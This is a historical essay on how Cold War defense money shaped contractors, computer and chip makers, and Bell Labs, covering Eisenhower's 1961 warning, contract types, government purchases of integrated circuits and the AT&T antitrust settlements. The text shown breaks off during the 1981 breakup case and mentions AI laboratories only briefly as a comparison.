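# How Cold War contractors, Bell Labs and federal research centers came to depend on defense money, and what that suggests for AI laboratories

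## Eisenhower's warnings and the system of defense contracting

On 17 January 1961, three days before he left office, President Dwight D. Eisenhower warned Americans in a televised farewell address about a "military-industrial complex", meaning the large permanent military establishment and the private firms that armed it. This complex grew up during the Cold War, when defense money also went to telephone engineers, policy analysts and university physicists. Some got a small part of their income from it, and others nearly all. Historians still argue about how far the money changed what these people studied, what they could publish and what their institutions were free to refuse. The same question now applies to frontier AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They earn most of their money from commercial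 customers, so the Cold War cases probably fit them only in part.

Eisenhower named two threats in the address, and most people remember only the one about arms. In the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, he said the country had no armaments industry before the Second World War because makers of plowshares could switch to swords when they had to. It could no longer risk improvising, so it had created a permanent arms industry. Three and a half million people worked directly in the defense establishment, and the country spent more on military security each year than all its corporations earned in net income. Eisenhower called the buildup an imperative need and did not ask anyone to dismantle it, but he asked government to guard against its "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought", and he trusted an informed public to keep it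 in check.

His other warning was about research. Science had become so expensive, he said, that the federal government paid for or directed a growing share of it, and at universities a government contract was becoming "virtually a substitute for intellectual curiosity". Federal jobs and money might come to dominate the nation's scholars. He also warned of influence in the other direction, saying that public policy might itself become the captive of a "scientific-technological elite". *Eisenhower cautions against 'Military-Industrial Complex' in farewell address* (Eaton, 1961), written for the UPI news agency on the night of the speech, combined his warnings into one about a "military-scientific industrial elite". That phrase obscures the difference between the problem of a university laboratory that cannot choose its own topics and that of a missile firm that can get Congress to buy a missile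 nobody needs.

### What Eisenhower meant

*Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 history of his presidency from Cornell University Press, shows that by May 1959 Eisenhower was considering a farewell address, though its theme came later. On 31 October 1960 Ralph Williams, a naval officer on the speechwriting staff, sent a memo to Malcolm Moos, the chief speechwriter, observing that the country had a permanent "war-based industry" for the first time and that generals who retired early were taking jobs in it. Moos had his own reasons to like the idea. Eisenhower's naval attaché kept leaving aerospace journals in his office, and Moos was astounded by the number of advertisements in them from defense firms. One of Moos's former graduate students was studying the retired officers who became defense executives. Moos had also taught at Johns Hopkins University and knew what part defense money played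 in university research.

The Los Angeles Times' *Ending the debate* (2010) counted 29 drafts of the speech, 21 of them unknown until Moos's papers were found in a boathouse. Williams remembered that "war-based" was replaced by "military" during drafting, but the Los Angeles Times' *Papers shed new light on Eisenhower's farewell address* (2010) reported that the papers showed "military" already in the first draft.

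Some of the revisions softened the charge. Moos added "whether sought or unsought" so that nobody would read the passage as an accusation of plotting, and the president's brother, Milton Eisenhower, added the line about an alert citizenry. It is unclear whether the phrase ever included Congress. John T. Correll writes in Air & Space Forces Magazine that Eisenhower considered "military-industrial-congressional complex" but decided against it, while *Eisenhower for Our Time* finds no sign of this in the surviving drafts. But Eisenhower did describe in his memoirs how towns that profit from a plant or a base press their representatives to keep it at full strength.

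Eisenhower's own later explanation fits the softened text. The Eisenhower Foundation's *Eisenhower Explains the Origins and Meaning of His “Military-Industrial Complex” Warning (1967)* summarizes his June 1967 letter to a professor who had asked about the warning's origins. Eisenhower did not believe that any group in the country wanted war. He feared an "identity of interest", in which officers, firms and politicians would each have ordinary reasons to favor more armaments in peacetime, without any need for a conspiracy. Harold Stassen, who served in his administration, recalled him giving a harsher warning at a meeting in December 1954, when he told the defense secretary and the service chiefs that military and industrial leaders who teamed up to hand out contracts could "dictate the whole country". The 1967 letter is the better guide to the speech because it is Eisenhower's own account,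 while Stassen was reporting from memory.

The research warning is harder to interpret, because Eisenhower liked scientists and evidently did not have his own advisers in mind when he warned of an elite. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, he gave a committee of scientists direct access to the White House. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) describes a hospital visit a few months before Eisenhower's death, when he asked his former science adviser James Killian about "my scientists" and praised them as one of the few groups he had met in Washington that was not out for itself.

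Herbert York, a physicist, sat on that committee and then became the first director of research and engineering at the U.S. Department of Defense. Sixteen years after the speech, in *Eisenhower's other warning*, York (1977) identified the elite as "hard-sell technologists" who exploited Sputnik and the supposed "missile gap" with the Soviet Union to promote expensive and overcomplicated weapons. His view carries some weight because he had worked fairly closely with Eisenhower for three years, but it is his own interpretation, and he quotes no conversation in which Eisenhower confirmed it.

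Eisenhower's remarks at his press conference the day after the speech lend York some support. When a reporter asked about the scientific elite, he complained about magazine advertisements showing Titan and Atlas missiles, which he thought were teaching Americans to see weaponry as the country's only business. Jerome Wiesner, another science adviser, connected the speech with nuclear testing. In the MIT Media Lab's *President Eisenhower's Changing Search for Peace*, he recalled the pressure that Lewis Strauss of the Atomic Energy Commission and the physicist Edward Teller put on Eisenhower to abandon a moratorium on tests, and he believed that Eisenhower's unease at giving way led to the warning. Wiesner misremembered the phrase as "Military-Industrial-Educational Complex", so his account calls for some caution. All three men were talking about people who used technical authority to sell weapons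 or block arms control, not about the speech's sentences on money and scholars, which bear most directly on laboratories.

### The size of the system and who worked in it

Before the Second World War, the government made most of its own weapons in arsenals. By 1958, according to Correll, arsenals accounted for less than a tenth of production, and 30 of the 50 largest industrial corporations did defense work. In 1961, defense spending made up 50.8 percent of federal outlays and 9.3 percent of gross domestic product, and about a third of the defense budget went to procurement, research and development.

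Jack Raymond of the New York Times published a similar survey two days after Eisenhower left office, and *Eisenhower for Our Time* reports his figures. He found that 59 percent of an $80.9 billion budget went to national security. That category was probably broader than Correll's, which would explain the higher percentage. He also found that the federal government supported more than 60 percent of the nation's scientific research, that a handful of large companies held most defense contracts, and that the 100 leading contractors employed 726 former high-ranking officers.

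The proportions are very different now. The federal share of research spending has fallen well below half since the 1960s, as companies' research budgets outgrew the government's, and Correll put defense at 3.1 percent of gross domestic product nearly 60 years after the speech. But federal spending on university research and development grew in absolute terms. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, it rose from about $4 billion in 1960, in 2020 dollars, to more than $46 billion in 2020. That total covers all federal agencies, not just the military.

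Defense money for weapons and research went mainly to four kinds of institution:

- A prime contractor is a firm, such as Boeing or Douglas Aircraft, that contracts directly with the government for a whole system and hires subcontractors for its parts.
- A corporate laboratory does research for a parent company that has a business of its own. Bell Labs, the research arm of the Bell telephone system, is the best-known case.
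- A federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) is a research organization that a contractor runs and the government mainly pays for, under a long-term agreement with one agency, its sponsor. RAND, which analyzed strategy and weapons for the Air Force, became one; federal rules now define the category in detail.
- A university laboratory belongs to a university and pays for its research largely with grants and contracts, often from several agencies at once.

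People and ideas moved among the four. Rigden lists an executive vice president of Bell Labs and the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology among the scientists who met Eisenhower eleven days after Sputnik and would become his advisers. Wiesner recalled that persistent reports from RAND about Soviet missiles led to the panel that recommended the Minuteman, an American long-range missile. RAND, which depended on Air Force money, thus helped shape what the Air Force bought.

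### How the money arrived

The government could not settle the price of a missile that engineers had not yet designed, as it could for boots, so it changed who carried the risk. Under a fixed-price contract, the firm receives an agreed sum and absorbs any overrun. Under a cost-plus contract, the government repays the firm's allowable costs, those accepted under the contract and government rules, and adds a fee. The fee can be a dollar amount fixed at the start or an incentive fee that shrinks as costs rise.

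Suppose the government and a firm expect a project to cost $100 million, plus $7 million in profit for the firm, but the project ends up costing $130 million. Under the incentive contract in this example, the firm bears a fifth of the overrun.

| Contract | Government pays | Firm's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed price | $107 million | loss of $23 million |
| Cost plus fixed fee | $137 million | gain of $7 million |
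| Cost plus incentive fee | $131 million | gain of $1 million |

The fixed fee does not reward the firm for the extra $30 million. (A fee set as a percentage of actual cost would, but federal law forbids it.) The overrun also does the firm little harm, and its engineers stay employed in the meantime. In return for carrying the risk, the government can inspect the firm's costs and has a say in the work while it is under way. This oversight may matter more to a laboratory than the fee.

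The government often supplied the factory as well, with a military service owning the buildings, the machine tools or both while the firm ran the plant. This spared the firm a large investment, but the firm could not freely use the equipment for civilian customers. Some critics concluded that the large weapons firms had become private in name only, though that claim needs separate evidence.

Government-owned plant also makes contractors' profits harder to judge. Correll cites a General Accounting Office study that found defense work, with some exceptions, less profitable than commercial work between 1966 and 1969. Senator William Proxmire maintained that aerospace profits ran more than 10 percent higher than those of American industry in general. Correll is not a neutral judge, since he edited the Air Force Association's magazine for 18 years and the association had campaigned for weapons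 such as the B-70 bomber. The disagreement may arise partly from whether profit is measured against sales or against the firm's own capital. A $7 million fee on $137 million of sales is a return of about 5 percent. If the firm has invested only $20 million of its own capital, because the government owns the rest, the same fee is a return of 35 percent.

Firms could also recover money for research that no agency had ordered. A company counts such research as overhead, along with rent and accounting, and spreads the cost over everything it sells. Suppose it spends $10 million on projects it chose itself, and government contracts cover 80 percent of its overhead. If the government accepts the expense, the company recovers $8 million through those contracts. It may well describe the work as self-funded, though taxpayers covered most of it. A company that hopes for repayment also has a reason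 to pick topics its military customer will like. Universities charge overhead on their research contracts too. The payments help cover buildings and administration, so a whole university can come to rely on contracts that only a few departments hold.

### Measuring dependence

The obvious way to measure an institution's reliance on the government is its dependence share, the fraction of its revenue that comes from the government. A firm that gets $400 million of its $1 billion annual revenue from the government has a dependence share of 40 percent.

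The 40 percent share leaves out most of what matters about a firm's position. One firm with that share might make radios in its own factory and sell much the same sets to airlines, and several competitors could fill the military's order if it dropped out. Another might make farm machinery and also missile guidance units, which it builds in an Air Force plant with Air Force tools. The guidance units have no civilian use, and no other company knows how to make them.

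It leaves out, among other things, who owns the equipment and whether other buyers exist. If the military orders stop, the radio maker still has a factory, while the guidance business loses its tools along with its customer. The radio maker can also look for more airline business, but the guidance engineers have spent years learning to satisfy a single customer, and little of what they know will help them sell tractors.

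Buyer dependence exists when the government cannot easily replace a supplier, and it gives the supplier bargaining power. The Air Force could drop the radio maker with little effect, but dropping the guidance maker would put the missile at risk. The guidance maker can therefore resist a price cut or ask for help when it gets into trouble, even though it needs the Air Force more than the radio maker does. Correll notes that by the 1970s only one supplier remained for some of the goods the military needed. Eisenhower's warning about the arms industry applies most strongly where buyer dependence is high. His worry about scholars and federal money fits the opposite case, in which a laboratory depends on one agency's contracts and the agency could replace it the next year.

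A laboratory might take nearly all its money from the Air Force and still do the work it would have chosen anyway, so a high dependence share is not enough to show that anything went wrong. The evidence has to come from what happened to the institution, and three things are worth following in the Cold War cases. The first is the research agenda, including who chose the problems and which problems people dropped because nobody would fund them. The second is openness, or whether researchers could publish their results, discuss them with colleagues and take on students or staff who had no security clearance. The third is autonomy, the institution's freedom to run its own affairs, which includes turning down contracts, taking on other customers and giving its sponsor unwelcome advice.

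## The government as first customer for computers and integrated circuits

The American computer and microchip industries both began with the government as their main customer, and both soon outgrew it. The government was an anchor customer, a buyer whose large early orders make a new product worth producing. For a few years, some of the companies had dependence shares as high as any missile firm's. Many of them were still free to choose their own designs and find other buyers, partly because they sold the military more products than research.

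### How early orders bring down the price

A new component is expensive until manufacturers have made it in quantity, which they have little reason to do while few buyers will pay the price. A customer with an urgent need can solve this problem by placing a large order at a high price. The manufacturer's costs then fall as it gains production experience, and civilian buyers begin to order the component.

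Chipmakers use much of their experience to raise the yield, the share of circuits that work. *Anteing Up* (Slomovic 1988), a RAND paper on the government's role in microelectronics, reports that in the 1970s about 9 percent of a new circuit's output typically survived processing and testing, compared with 26 percent of a mature circuit's. At the higher yield, the same batch of silicon produces nearly three times as many circuits to sell.

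Engineers describe the fall in cost with a learning curve, in which cost drops by a fixed fraction each time cumulative output doubles:

C = C₀ × b^d, where d = log₂(Q/Q₀)

C₀ is the unit cost when the firm has made Q₀ units, C is the unit cost when it has made Q, and d is the number of doublings in between. The factor b is the share of the cost that remains after each doubling. Slomovic reports a b of 0.68 for one type of memory chip, measured on the price per bit.

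The size of a government order matters as well as the price. Suppose a firm has made 10,000 circuits and the latest ones cost it $50 each. The cost falls to $34 by the 20,000th circuit and about $23 by the 40,000th. Now suppose the government orders 200,000 circuits at $25 each. The firm loses money on each circuit until it has made about 35,000 in total, when its cost reaches $25. By the end of the order the cost is about $9, and the average over the whole order is about $16, so the firm makes a good profit. It can then also sell to a civilian manufacturer that will pay no more than $10. A small order at the same price would have left it with a loss.

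The example assumes that the whole decline comes from experience. In practice, chipmakers also cut costs by using larger wafers and moving assembly to lower-wage countries, and they might have made some of those savings without the government's orders.

### From codebreaking machines to SAGE

At the end of the Second World War, the Navy wanted to keep the engineers who had built its codebreaking machines, but they turned down civil service jobs. *Military Roots*, a chapter of Kenneth Flamm's history *Creating the Computer*, describes how two reserve officers proposed a private company instead. Seventeen companies declined to invest before the officers found a backer with Navy connections. The new firm, Engineering Research Associates (ERA), was not yet eligible for large government contracts, so the Navy bent its rules and gave noncompetitive contracts to ERA and a sister firm under the same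 management.

In 1947 the Navy ordered a general-purpose computer from ERA, which delivered it in December 1950. A year later ERA received permission to sell a commercial version, but built only one. A later model, also developed for the Navy, did better, with twenty machines built. By one estimate, ERA produced 80 percent, by value, of the computers sold in the United States through 1952. But the company learned little about civilian customers from building machines to the Navy's specifications and handing them over. It offered its first commercial model without documentation or an operating system.

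J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly had business customers in mind from the start. They had built the ENIAC, an early electronic computer, for the Army, and in 1946 they left the University of Pennsylvania to start their own firm. Their first important backer was the Census Bureau, a civilian agency. Short of cash, they also agreed to build a missile-guidance computer for Northrop Aircraft at a fixed price of $100,000, but building it cost them $278,000. In 1948 their company failed a security clearance. It later obtained one, but by then it had lost the chance at several important government contracts. Eckert and Mauchly sold out to Remington Rand in early 1950, and the Census Bureau received the first UNIVAC the next year. Remington Rand eventually built 46 UNIVACs.

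IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers in the late 1940s. When the Korean War began in 1950, Thomas Watson Jr. persuaded his father, who headed the company, that the government would take about twenty machines. IBM first called the computer the Defense Calculator, then renamed it the 701. It rented for $20,000 a month, while other IBM machines rented for about $300. Government demand also helped launch the much cheaper 650, a business machine announced in 1953. IBM's Washington office promised to sell fifty of them to government users, and the company eventually sold more than a thousand in all.

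The largest order was for SAGE, a network of computers that the Air Force commissioned to track Soviet bombers approaching North America. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) led the design, and IBM built the computers. According to IBM's own history of the project, SAGE accounted for 80 percent of the company's computing revenue between 1952 and 1955, and more than 7,000 employees were involved by 1958. Noble writes in *IBM Research Center* that over half of IBM's electronic data-processing revenue in the 1950s came from Air Force contracts, which included a program for the B-52 bomber. The two figures are compatible because IBM's commercial computer sales grew in the second half of the decade. Neither figure measures the whole company's dependence on defense money, since IBM also had a profitable business in punched-card machines.

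Sources differ on how much money SAGE brought IBM. IBM counts 56 computers at $30 million each, or about $1.7 billion, while *History of Computing #1*, from Dr. Dobb's, puts the company's income from the project at about $500 million. The higher figure may include costs that did not go to IBM. The company also learned from the project how to manufacture magnetic-core memory, which became the standard type in computers for well over a decade, and it drew on SAGE for Sabre, an airline reservation system.

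### Minuteman, Apollo and the market for circuits

An integrated circuit combines transistors and other components in a single piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments demonstrated an early version in 1958, and in 1959 Robert Noyce of Fairchild Semiconductor found a practical way to manufacture one. The military had strong reasons to want integrated circuits. A 1952 study found that vacuum tubes kept 60 percent of the Navy's electronic equipment from working satisfactorily, and missiles needed light, reliable electronics. FedTech's *How Government Helped Spur Microchip Industry* (2018) quotes the historian Leslie Berlin as saying that the Defense Department was "willing to pay almost anything" for such a circuit.

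Private companies were more cautious than the government about integrated circuits. IBM, the largest private customer of every major semiconductor firm in 1960, decided against using them in its new System/360 computers. In 1962 NASA announced that the Apollo spacecraft's guidance computer would use integrated circuits, and the Air Force soon chose them for its Minuteman II missile's guidance system. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computer used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each, and Minuteman had become the larger buyer by 1965.

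The economist John Tilton estimated the government's share of the market in these years. Slomovic reproduces his figures, which cover NASA and several other agencies as well as the Defense Department. The column for other buyers is total sales minus government sales.

| Year | Total sales ($ million) | Government ($ million) | Other buyers ($ million) | Government share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 100% |
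| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 1 | 94% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 6 | 85% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 22 | 72% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 70 | 53% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 130 | 43% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 197 | 37% |

The government's share fell because other customers began buying. Its purchases rose every year and were almost thirty times as large in 1968 as in 1962. Apollo accounted for only a small part of this spending. At the museum's prices, Apollo's circuits cost $4 million to $6 million in all, while the government spent $111 million on circuits through 1965. NASA's order probably mattered more for the number of circuits and the example it set than for the money.

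The government also helped firms by making progress payments, so they did not have to wait until delivery for their money. It wanted a second source as well, meaning another company able to make the same circuit. This made the government less dependent on a single supplier and spread know-how through the industry. New firms often welcomed second sources because customers were more willing to adopt a product that an established company also made.

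Some military circuits were sold to civilian customers almost unchanged. In May 1964 the trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported Fairchild's claim that its low-priced industrial circuits differed from its military ones only in their operating temperature range.

### Whether civilian demand would have come anyway

There was some civilian demand before the government's orders had taken effect. The A. C. Nielsen Company was interested in automating its tabulation by 1946. *Computing the American Way* traces IBM, Burroughs, Remington Rand and National Cash Register back to the office-machine boom of the late 19th century, so these firms already knew the businesses that would later buy computers. The Bell telephone system was a large enough customer to justify the research that led to the transistor. For semiconductor devices of all kinds, including single transistors, the government's share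 never exceeded 48 percent between 1955 and 1977.

Defense orders may have delayed IBM's first business computer. IBM had started it as an experimental project in 1949, but moved engineers from that project to the Defense Calculator when the Korean War began. The business computer did not reach customers until 1954.

But few private companies were willing to go first. Investors refused to back ERA, and according to History of Computer Communications' *The Entrance of IBM*, the prevailing opinion in 1950 was that eight or ten large computers would satisfy everyone. Integrated circuits had almost no civilian buyers until 1964. Businesses would probably have bought both products eventually, since both were so useful. The government's orders most likely brought those purchases forward by some years, though nobody can say how many. The evidence for this is stronger for circuits than for computers,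 because Tilton's figures show civilian sales growing only after two years of almost purely government buying. That sequence does not prove that the orders caused the growth, since the technology was improving at the same time.

### Selling products or taking research contracts

A firm that sells the military a finished circuit can choose how to make it, as long as the circuit meets the specifications. A research contract gives the sponsor a say earlier, while the engineers are still deciding what to try. In the 1950s each service paid for its own approach to smaller electronics. The Army spent $26 million on a program of small modules, mainly at RCA, while the Navy worked on thin-film circuits and the Air Force on what it called molecular electronics. The integrated circuit fit none of these programs. Kilby developed his without government funding, though he knew the military was interested.

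A 1977 MIT study that Slomovic quotes found that "substantially none" of the major semiconductor innovations came directly from defense-sponsored projects. Government money was more useful once an invention existed. The Air Force gave Texas Instruments $1.15 million to design and make silicon circuits after Kilby's demonstration, and Slomovic considers the military's support at that stage critical.

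Fairchild also owed its start to military demand. Noyce recalled in ETHW's *Oral-History:Robert N. Noyce* that the company chose silicon transistors over another device because they already had a market, which was "primarily a military market". Historians often credit him with limiting Fairchild's government research contracts so that its own engineers could choose which problems to work on. His published remarks fit that account but do not prove it. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, written while he ran Fairchild's semiconductor division, Noyce estimated that $2 million of government money had led to about $100 million of research and development on integrated circuits, much of it sponsored by companies. He had reason to stress the companies' contribution, and they may have recovered part of their spending as overhead on government orders. Even so, a company that initially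 pays for a project itself can pursue an approach that no military sponsor has chosen.

It can also keep control of the results. Bell Labs feared that the military would classify the transistor, so it told the services about the device only a week before the public announcement. Bell later licensed its transistor patents widely. SAGE falls between the two kinds of sale. IBM sold computers to the Air Force, but according to Noble, much of the money paid for research and development. IBM still gained technology it could use commercially.

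### The Very High Speed Integrated Circuit program

By 1979 military and aerospace buyers took only about 10 percent of the semiconductors that American firms sold on the open market, down from half in 1960. Many chipmakers no longer wanted the business. The military ordered in unpredictable quantities, needed chips that could withstand radiation and extreme temperatures, and expected suppliers to keep making the same chip for as long as a weapon stayed in service. The chips in military weapons fell further behind the best commercial ones. Some firms still sold a good deal to the military. *Military Contracting in Silicon Valley* notes that the chipmaker AMD played down its military business while it was the Pentagon's fifth-largest direct supplier of integrated circuits.

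In 1979 the Defense Department began the Very High Speed Integrated Circuit (VHSIC) program to regain its place at the leading edge of chip technology. Its initial budget was about $200 million, but by 1988 the program's cost was nearly $1 billion. The department preferred to contract with defense electronics firms because it thought they were more likely to put the chips into weapons, but it encouraged them to work with commercial chipmakers. The contractors could choose their own technical approaches, and they added about $300 million of their own money, probably because they hoped for commercial sales.

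But the department restricted commercial use of the chips and the new manufacturing methods because it feared that the Soviet Union would copy them. It also wanted the contractors to share the technology with other defense firms. The contractors instead wanted to sell the technology commercially and keep it from their rivals. IBM avoided the sharing requirement by combining its VHSIC work with proprietary technology that the department could not force it to disclose.

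Some companies stayed out because of the specialized designs and possible security restrictions. The program met its first-phase technical goals, but by 1988 only one system, the F-111D jet, was receiving new circuit cards with VHSIC chips. Managers of other weapons programs did not want to risk an untried and expensive part. Intel had refused to join from the start, and by then it was preparing to release the 80486, a commercial chip with more than a million transistors.

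## How the Defense Department shielded the Bell System from antitrust

Many chipmakers dropped their military business once they had enough civilian customers. The Bell System had civilian customers from the start, including nearly everyone in the United States with a telephone, but it kept working for the military. The Defense Department came to rely on Bell so heavily that it twice tried to stop the Justice Department from breaking Bell up, succeeding in 1956 and failing in 1982.

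### Why the military needed Bell

American Telephone and Telegraph (AT&T), the Bell System's parent company, controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of its local ones. Its local telephone companies bought all their equipment from another subsidiary, Western Electric, which manufactured what Bell Labs designed. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, an economics working paper by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), reports that AT&T had about 598,000 employees and operating revenue of $2.9 billion. In 1950 Bell Labs had a staff of 6,000. A third of them were scientists and engineers, about 1 percent of the country's total.

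The military had seen what Bell Labs' staff could do in the Second World War, when they helped invent the Allies' superior radar and took on about a thousand other projects, from tank radios to machines for scrambling secret messages. In 1949 Bell began running Sandia, one of the main laboratories for developing nuclear weapons. History of Computer Communications' *The U.S. vs. Western Union Lawsuit* adds that AT&T was building missiles by the early 1950s and would soon get a large contract for SAGE, the air-defense network. Few other companies, if any, could both design such systems and manufacture them on this scale.

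Telephone customers paid for much of Bell's research capacity. Regulators let Bell charge enough to cover its costs and earn a set return on its capital, so it could keep a large research staff whether or not the military had work for it. In 1956, 58 percent of Bell's patents had their main use outside telecommunications, which Watzinger and colleagues attribute to war work and basic research. That figure doesn't measure the military share of Bell Labs' work, because it includes basic research that no military service had ordered and may omit secret projects. Defense work probably made up a small share of Bell's revenue, given the size of its telephone business, but the Defense Department depended heavily on Bell.

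### The suit and the settlement

On 14 January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against monopolies. It accused them of shutting other manufacturers out of the telephone equipment market through exclusive contracts and refusals to license patents. The department wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and license its patents to everyone at reasonable royalties. The suit was largely the personal project of Holmes Baldridge, a Justice Department lawyer who had been chief counsel to a 1930s investigation of the telephone business.

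Early in 1952 AT&T, with the Defense Department's support, got the lawsuit frozen by arguing that the Korean War effort needed Bell. When Eisenhower took office the next January, the company began lobbying for dismissal. Stanley Barnes, the new head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, had inherited 144 cases and wanted to settle as many as possible. At private meetings in April and July, Justice Department officials suggested that they would drop their demand for a breakup if AT&T offered something that kept them from looking soft on monopoly. Attorney General Herbert Brownell asked the company to propose concessions it could make "with no real injury". He also met its representatives at a resort hotel away from Washington. Kauper (2009), a later head of the Antitrust Division, calls the circumstances of the agreement "somewhat peculiar" in the memoir *The AT&T Case*.

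Defense Secretary Charles Wilson sent Brownell a memorandum saying that separating Western Electric from Bell would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". Watzinger and colleagues mention it in connection with AT&T's 1954 proposal. *AT&T Aftermath of Antitrust* (Bolling, 1983), a study by an Army colonel who managed military communications, describes a letter of 10 July 1953 in which Wilson urged Brownell to drop the suit. The memorandum and the letter may be the same document. Bolling also reports that a federal judge later cited evidence that AT&T had prepared the letter itself.

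AT&T presented its checklist of acceptable concessions in May 1954 and formally submitted it in June. The only major concession was an offer to license all its patents at reasonable royalties. Investors already seemed to expect a good outcome for the company. Early in 1954 its shares had risen about 11 percent more than market movements would explain, with a jump in March, around the time Brownell met Bell's managers to discuss the case.

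In the fall of 1955 the Justice Department asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulated interstate telephone service, for advice. Bernard Strassburg, an FCC staff lawyer, drafted a reply describing the commission's powers over telephone rates. He included a paragraph admitting that the FCC did not know whether Western Electric's prices were as low as competition would have made them, and another implying that it lacked the resources to use its powers fully. The commissioners deleted both paragraphs. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *The Breakup of "Ma Bell"*, the FCC told the department that it did not consider a separation necessary. In December the department told AT&T that it would consider a decree of the general kind the company had proposed.

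Judge Thomas Meaney signed the consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce, on 24 January 1956. He had heard no testimony and ruled on none of the charges, and AT&T admitted nothing. Its main terms covered patents and lines of business:

- Bell had to license its 7,820 existing patents, about 1.3 percent of all unexpired American patents, without royalties. The free licenses were open to any applicant except RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already had cross-licensing agreements with Bell.
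- Bell had to license its later patents at reasonable royalties, which the court would set if the two sides could not agree.
- AT&T could sell only regulated communications services, apart from some incidental business and anything it did for the federal government.
- Western Electric could make only the kinds of equipment that Bell's telephone companies used, but it could make anything for the government or the government's contractors.

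*United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (Biunno, 1981), a later ruling on the meaning of the decree, sets out the exemptions for government work. They let Bell keep building missiles and running Sandia, so the decree closed off new civilian markets to the company but left its military business alone. Broadcasting Telecasting, a trade magazine, reported the week after the decree that AT&T also had to sell Westrex, a film-sound subsidiary with sales of $16 million in 1955.

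### The House report and Barnes's defense

Antitrust officials called the decree a major victory. In 1957 a House subcommittee began investigating whether the decree was in the public interest, and the next spring it held the hearings published as the House Judiciary Committee's *Consent Decree Program of the Department of Justice* (1958). In January 1959 the committee's *Report of the Antitrust Subcommittee* (1959) called the decree "devoid of merit and ineffective as an instrument" of antitrust policy, because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier. The report blamed Brownell's unwillingness to pursue the case and the Defense Department's intense lobbying.

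Barnes maintained that confining Bell to a regulated business was enough. Regulators could keep it from charging too much, he thought, and other equipment suppliers would no longer find themselves shut out. (Watzinger and colleagues call him the presiding judge, but he was the government's chief antitrust lawyer.)

Some evidence supported Barnes. Shortly before the suit, California's utility regulators had found that Western Electric's prices were 45 percent below the average for independent manufacturers. But his argument required regulators who could check those prices themselves, and the paragraphs Strassburg lost from his draft suggest that the FCC could not. In the early 1970s the commission itself said it could not regulate Western Electric's pricing effectively. Bell's telephone companies also kept refusing to connect telephones not made by Western Electric. The subcommittee was therefore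 right that the decree failed to open the telephone equipment market, though it could not yet have known how much good the free patents would do elsewhere.

### What the free patents did

Watzinger and colleagues measured that effect by counting how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. Inventors still had to cite a Bell patent they built on, even when they no longer paid for it, so citations roughly measure follow-on innovation. The researchers took the list of licensed patents from the 1958 hearings and focused on those published before 1949, because the lawsuit could not have affected Bell's decision to file them.

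They then looked for control patents with the same publication year, technology class and number of citations up to 1949. They found matches for 4,533 of 4,731 Bell patents, with 70,180 controls in all. Citations to the two groups moved closely together from 1949 to 1954. In 1955 other companies began to cite the Bell patents more often than the controls, probably because AT&T had already offered to license them. The gap closed in 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

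Over the first five years, follow-on citations to the Bell patents rose by 17 percent, or about 1,000 citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. Start-ups and individual inventors cited the patents 32 percent more often, while large, old companies cited them about 6 percent more often. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of the net sales price. Small firms probably benefited less from saving these royalties than from no longer having to bargain with the largest company in the world.

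All of the gain came outside telecommunications. A manufacturer could now use Bell's telephone patents for free, but it still could not sell equipment to the Bell companies, which owned most of the market. This result matches the House subcommittee's complaint. By preventing a breakup, the Defense Department also made it easier to separate the effect of free patents from that of new competition.

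The exact percentage is somewhat uncertain because patent examiners add some citations themselves, and most of the yearly differences are statistically significant only at the 10 percent level. The abstract of the journal version, *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), also reports a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications, and does not give the 17 percent figure. Bell had also licensed its patents fairly freely before the decree, notably those on the transistor, perhaps partly because of the lawsuit. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, thought the 1949 suit had allowed independent chipmakers to "really get started".

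Bell's own research changed too, as its engineers built on its earlier patents less often and the company shifted toward telecommunications, the only civilian business it could still enter. The clearest change in Bell's research agenda therefore came from an antitrust settlement, not a military sponsor. The Defense Department contributed indirectly by supporting a deal that kept the company intact. In 1954 AT&T had not offered to stay out of other businesses, but its managers thought they would lose little by giving up computers, which were still a small industry.

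### The Pentagon tries again in 1981

Thomas Kauper, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in the early 1970s, thought the 1956 decree was profoundly anticompetitive because it kept AT&T out of new markets. In November 1974 he filed another suit, this time to separate AT&T from its local telephone companies as well as from Western Electric. AT&T now had rivals with an interest in the outcome, such as Microwave Communications, Inc. (MCI), which sold long-distance service and needed connections to AT&T's local exchanges to reach customers.

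The trial opened on 15 January 1981, days before Ronald Reagan became president. On 21 February Caspar Weinberger, the new defense secretary, wrote to Attorney General William French Smith that command of the country's strategic weapons depended heavily on AT&T's network. He later told a Senate committee that he had urged Smith to drop the case. On 8 April his deputy, Frank Carlucci, asked William Baxter, who now ran the Antitrust Division, in writing to do the same. Baxter replied through the press that he did not intend to drop the case just because the Defense Department was concerned, and promised to litigate it "to the eyeballs".

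The Defense Communications Agency, which managed the military's long-distance communications, then wrote a study of what a breakup would do. Its officials argued that one organization had to plan the whole telephone network, set its technical standards and restore service after an attack. They did not believe separate companies could respond as quickly under contracts with one another, and they predicted that a breakup would have a "lethal long-term effect" on the network. They completed the study on 30 June and gave a copy to AT&T, whose lawyers offered it as evidence at the trial.

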